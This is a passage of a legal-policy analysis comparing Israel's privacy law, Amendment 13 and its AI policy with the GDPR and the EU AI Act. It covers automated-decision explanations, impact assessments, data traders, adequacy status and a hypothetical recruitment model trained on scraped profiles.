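The prohibition has exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for human involvement, present their own view and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble also mentions an explanation, but Article 22 does not, and scholars disagree about whether the person can demand one.

Her proposal would settle that question in Israel by letting people demand a proportionate explanation of any decision that affects their rights and rests wholly or mainly on automated processing. Because of the word "mainly", a company could not avoid the duty to explain simply by having an employee approve each result. For these decisions, she proposes only a right to an explanation, without the European prohibition.

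The present law lets people ask for the correction or deletion of inaccurate information and for removal from direct-marketing databases. Aridor Hershkovitz proposes a broader right to erasure, which would let people have data deleted after they withdraw consent, or if the processing broke the law or departed from its original purpose. She bases it on Article 17 of the GDPR, which she notes also covers conclusions drawn from a person's data. The right has exceptions, and she does not address what should happen to a model already trained on the deleted data. The regulator comes closer to this problem in the draft, which says that the existing right to correct information may sometimes require a company to correct the algorithm, if that is the only way to stop it from repeating the error.

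### Impact assessments instead of notification

The regulator told the Knesset committee that the duty to notify the regulator of large sensitive databases would help make up for the shorter register. Each notice includes a document describing the data, the purposes, any transfers abroad and the main security risks. One official said the duty would preserve a "minimal level" of privacy protection.

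Aridor Hershkovitz considers this approach mistaken. The duty begins only when a database reaches the threshold, by which time the controller is already processing the data. It also works only if the regulator has the staff to study every notice and act quickly. Meanwhile, the controller can wait to see whether the regulator finds a fault. The EU abolished its own general duty to notify because it created costs without always improving protection.

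She would replace notification with a duty to carry out impact assessments, first when a company develops its technology and then at regular intervals. The company would have to look for ways to achieve its business aims with less harm to privacy, and document its work so it could later prove what it had done. At present, controllers of databases at the high security level must survey their risks every 18 months, but this is not a full privacy assessment.

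In the AI draft, the regulator also recommends these assessments before any use of AI with personal information, especially for high-risk systems, though it acknowledges that Israeli law does not generally require them. It says they help organisations show that a system serves its aim, that no less intrusive alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm to privacy. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler criticised the regulator for not specifying which systems need an assessment. Aridor Hershkovitz's monograph is similarly unspecific, since it would require assessments only "in certain circumstances" without listing those circumstances.

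Assessments would probably do more than notices to change how a company designs a product. But they are internal documents, and a regulator that receives no notices may not know which companies to ask for them. Aridor Hershkovitz gives good reasons for adding assessments, but weaker ones for abolishing notification of the largest sensitive databases.

### A hypothetical hiring model

The following hypothetical example does not come from Aridor Hershkovitz or the regulator. A recruitment firm scrapes 150,000 public profiles from a professional networking site and trains a model to rate people's reliability. Employers send the firm the names of job applicants, and it finds each applicant's profile and returns a score.

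Under the present law, the profiles are personal information and the collection is a database. The firm has no duty to notify the people in the database, because it never approached them. Whether it needs their consent depends largely on whether the regulator and the courts keep reading "private affairs" broadly, which would cover the jobs listed in a profile. The firm can meet the purpose adherence requirement by naming recruitment as the database's purpose, provided that purpose is lawful. If the site prohibits scraping, the firm may also be processing data without the permission of the body in charge. It would probably have to notify the regulator if it kept reliability scores for at least 100,000 people, since personality assessments can count as specially sensitive information.

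The draft guidance would make the firm's position much harder to defend. The firm could argue that people join a professional network to find work, and that a hiring model has a more predictable use than a general-purpose one. But the regulator could still consider the system too risky for implied consent. In the draft, the regulator also specifically rejects inferring consent when a third party uses details a person has supplied to find their posts and make a decision about them, as an employer does when it sends the firm an applicant's name. The employer could ask applicants for consent, although they may feel unable to refuse. The firm has no similar opportunity to ask the people whose profiles it used for training.

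Aridor Hershkovitz's proposals might permit the training that the draft would probably prohibit. If the Knesset added a lawful basis for a company's own interests, the firm could rely on it without consent, but only if those interests outweighed the privacy of the people profiled. The firm would have to assess the risks beforehand and notify those people unless an exception applied. They could object on personal grounds and, if the firm had no sufficient reason to continue, ask it to delete their data. Even if the firm deleted the data, the trained model might keep patterns learned from their profiles.

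Rejected applicants could ask for an explanation if the employer had relied mainly on the score. But Aridor Hershkovitz limits this right to decisions that affect a person's legal rights or duties, and an employer could argue that nobody has a legal right to be hired. The GDPR's preamble avoids this problem by listing online recruitment without human involvement as an example of a decision with significant effects. An Israeli provision would need similar wording to protect these applicants reliably.

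## How she measures Israel against Europe

Aridor Hershkovitz usually starts from an article of the GDPR and asks how much of it Israel should adopt. She calls Europe's legislation an international benchmark for protecting personal data and using AI, and she thinks Amendment 13 leaves Israel below it. Other countries have moved towards the European rules, and she wants Israel to do the same, with changes to suit local conditions.

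### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to shape rules far beyond its borders. In Aridor Hershkovitz's account, the GDPR does this partly by applying to many foreign companies that handle data about people in the EU. It also restricts sending such data abroad. If the European Commission finds that a country's law protects data well enough, that country's companies avoid much of the resulting paperwork, so governments have a commercial reason to follow the European model.

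Her examples are legal changes in Japan, South Korea and California, all of which she dates to 2020. She says Japan and South Korea amended their laws to win the Commission's recognition, and California legislated in the spirit of the GDPR. South Korea fits this account well, since it amended its law in February 2020 and gained recognition in December 2021. But the Commission had already recognised Japan in January 2019, so the later amendment could at most have helped Japan keep that status. California was not seeking recognition. The examples are good evidence that European ideas spread, but only South Korea clearly supports her explanation of why they do.

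### Where she would depart from the GDPR

Aridor Hershkovitz concludes that further amendments should suit "the conditions of the country and its residents" and reflect what European countries have learned from applying the GDPR and adapting it to new technologies. She does not list these lessons, so her individual proposals are the best guide to what she means.

Data portability is the right to take one's data from one service to another. The GDPR introduced it to encourage competition and stop companies from locking customers in. The European right covers data that people supply or that a company records by observing them. Aridor Hershkovitz would extend it to all personal information collected about a person, whatever the lawful basis for collecting it, because a narrower right might leave customers tied to one platform.

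She also worries that portability could hurt small and medium-sized businesses, which might lose their customers' data to larger rivals in their first years. She would let the justice minister exempt some companies based on their size, age or market share, after consulting the regulator and with the Knesset committee's approval. The same concern for small firms shaped Amendment 13. Under the wider right, a larger company might still have to give a competitor data it had paid to obtain.

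She looks to California instead of Europe for rules on data traders. Critics of registration told the Knesset committee that most Western countries have no such duty for private companies. They also pointed to a correlation between registration duties and low income per person, weak human capital and low democracy scores. That correlation is weak evidence about the effects of registration, and California, which is rich and democratic, requires data traders to register.

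Amendment 13 does not use the term "data trader", and Aridor Hershkovitz thinks its wording could cover the whole online advertising industry. California's definition is clearer. It covers businesses that knowingly collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, however many people are involved. These businesses must register every year, while Israeli traders register once and then report changes.

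Aridor Hershkovitz would give Israel a clear definition, remove its threshold of 10,000 people and make traders declare what specially sensitive information they collect. California also lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered traders, who must check for new requests every 45 days. From 2028, outside auditors will check the traders' compliance every three years. She describes this system but does not specifically propose it for Israel, although it would probably help individuals more than the register alone.

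She is less certain about security officers. Israeli law requires one for any organisation that controls or holds at least five databases subject to registration or notification. A company with a single database of sensitive information on more than 100,000 people does not need one, even though a leak from it could do more harm. The GDPR requires suitable security measures but not a security officer, though many organisations appoint one anyway. Aridor Hershkovitz considers this approach for Israel but fears that organisations would take dropping the requirement as a sign that security matters less. She suggests that the rules might fit better in a separate cybersecurity law.

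Her proposals on foreign companies follow Europe more closely. The privacy law would sometimes apply to data about Israelis on servers abroad, and certain companies would need a representative in Israel. The regulator could also share evidence with its foreign counterparts, as Israel's securities regulator already can. She cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, which exposed information about some 47,000 Israeli Facebook users.

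The EU can make such demands because few large companies can afford to leave its market. Israel's market is much smaller, so a company might decide that a local representative is not worth the cost. Aridor Hershkovitz recognises this risk and says the duty must not harm competition or keep international companies out.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would state that companies may rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, unless people's rights outweigh those interests or another law requires consent. People would have an unconditional right to object. The proposal supports her view that consent should not be the only basis for processing, but the right to object would be stronger than in her version, which requires a personal reason.

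The package would also narrow the definition of personal data. Data would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. Aridor Hershkovitz relies on the broader European test, which also counts other people's means. If the EU adopts the narrower test, Israel will have to choose between following it and following the GDPR as she describes it.

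### Israel's adequacy decision

In January 2011 the European Commission found that Israel protects personal data adequately. Organisations in the EU can therefore send data to Israel without special contracts or separate permission for each transfer. A German company can send customer records to an Israeli analytics firm much as it would to a French one, if it follows the GDPR's other rules. The decision stayed in force when the GDPR replaced the law it was made under, and the Commission must now review it at least every four years.

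On 15 January 2024 the Commission confirmed the status of Israel and ten other countries and territories. Aridor Hershkovitz says that this recognition has great economic importance, and that Israel's promise to pass Amendment 13 influenced the talks. The Knesset passed the amendment almost seven months later, so the Commission could consider the promise but not the final law in its review. In its report, the Commission advised Israel to legislate the protections that until then existed only in lower-level rules.

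The talks also pressured the Knesset committee, which was already considering the bill in wartime at the request of Israel's National Security Council. Aridor Hershkovitz praises the committee for improving the bill instead of just approving it, but she regrets that few members other than its chair showed much interest in a law that affects the whole economy.

Amendment 13 partly follows the Commission's advice by establishing the regulator's position and functions in statute. But Aridor Hershkovitz concludes that the amendment does not raise protection in Israel to the European level, because the law still lacks general lawful bases and several individual rights.

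These gaps do not mean that Israel is about to lose its status. The EU's highest court held in 2015 that a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, which does not require identical rules. Israel has kept its status since 2011 despite most of the gaps she describes, and she does not predict in her conclusion that the Commission will withdraw it. In March 2026 she still cited the 2024 confirmation, and the next review is due by January 2028.

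Israel has also made special rules for data from the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under regulations issued in 2023, an Israeli organisation that receives such data must generally:

- tell the people concerned that it has their data
- delete the data on request if it holds them unlawfully or no longer needs them
- have a system for finding and removing data it no longer needs
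- keep the data accurate

The rules have exceptions and do not apply to data that people in Europe send to the organisation themselves. Since January 2025 they have also covered information about Israelis in a database that contains data transferred from Europe. An Israeli customer may therefore have a right to deletion if a company stores her details with those of French customers, but not if it keeps them in a database of only Israeli data.

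This strengthens Aridor Hershkovitz's case for extending notice and deletion to everyone. The Ministry of Justice had postponed new individual rights, yet the government wrote some of them for European data. This is also another reason to abolish the database requirement, since a person's rights should not depend on how a company arranges its files.

### Israel's AI policy

Israel has moved more slowly on AI legislation than the EU. In October 2022 it published a draft AI policy for comment. In a letter introducing the draft, the innovation minister called it the first time Israel had put government principles for AI to the public, and warned of risks such as invasions of privacy, cyberattacks and unlawful discrimination in decisions about people. The innovation and justice ministries issued the final policy in December 2023, according to Legal 500's *Israel: Artificial Intelligence* (2024),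 a guide for lawyers.

The policy leaves AI to the regulators of each sector, such as finance or health, and encourages voluntary standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it recommends flexible rules that rely largely on existing law and the OECD's AI principles. The risks identified in the policy include discrimination, a lack of human oversight and decisions that nobody can explain.

According to IAPP's *Proactive caution*, the government thinks it is too early for a general AI law. It argues that a statute is hard to change and could fall out of step with rules elsewhere, leaving Israeli companies to comply with a local law as well as foreign ones. The law firm White & Case lends some support to the first point, saying that efforts to regulate AI already seem to be struggling to keep up with the technology.

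The government's argument about costs is weaker for exporters than for firms that sell only in Israel. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so an Israeli company with European customers has to follow it whatever the Knesset does. An Israeli law that differed from the Act would add to that company's work, but one modelled on it might add little.

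The Privacy Protection Authority has dealt with AI by issuing guidance, first as advice for people who use generative AI and, in 2025, as draft guidance on AI systems. This approach fits the policy's preference for existing law, but it also shows the policy's main weakness, which is that a regulator relying on the privacy law is limited by the gaps in that law.

Aridor Hershkovitz came closest to addressing this question when she and Shwartz Altshuler objected that the 2025 draft bypassed the Knesset. Their objection is compatible with leaving AI to sector regulators, but it suggests that the Knesset would first have to update the laws those regulators enforce.

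Her colleagues Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane, Perl and Freiman went further when they signed the Israel Democracy Institute's December 2022 opinion on the draft policy. They welcomed the government's work as professional and comprehensive, but called for legislation and for Israel to adopt the bans in the EU's planned AI Act. Aridor Hershkovitz did not sign the opinion, so it is not evidence of her position.

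The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets stricter duties for high-risk ones, including many hiring tools. These tiers resemble the scale of risk that Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler found missing from the Israeli regulator's draft. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the Commission has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

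Supporters of Israel's approach can point to companies that held products back from Europe. In *Man vs. Machine*, an explainer published the week the Act entered into force, Shwartz Altshuler reported that Meta did not intend to launch its future advanced models in the EU and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple had announced a similar decision about Apple Intelligence, and many European start-ups feared new costs and bureaucracy. But companies that oppose a law have reason to emphasise its drawbacks, and Apple began offering Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU in spring 2025.

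Aridor Hershkovitz discusses neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention in her chapter of proposed reforms. Israel signed the convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, when it opened for signature in September 2024. The convention would not require Israel to pass a general AI law, because it lets each country decide how to address the risks from private companies.
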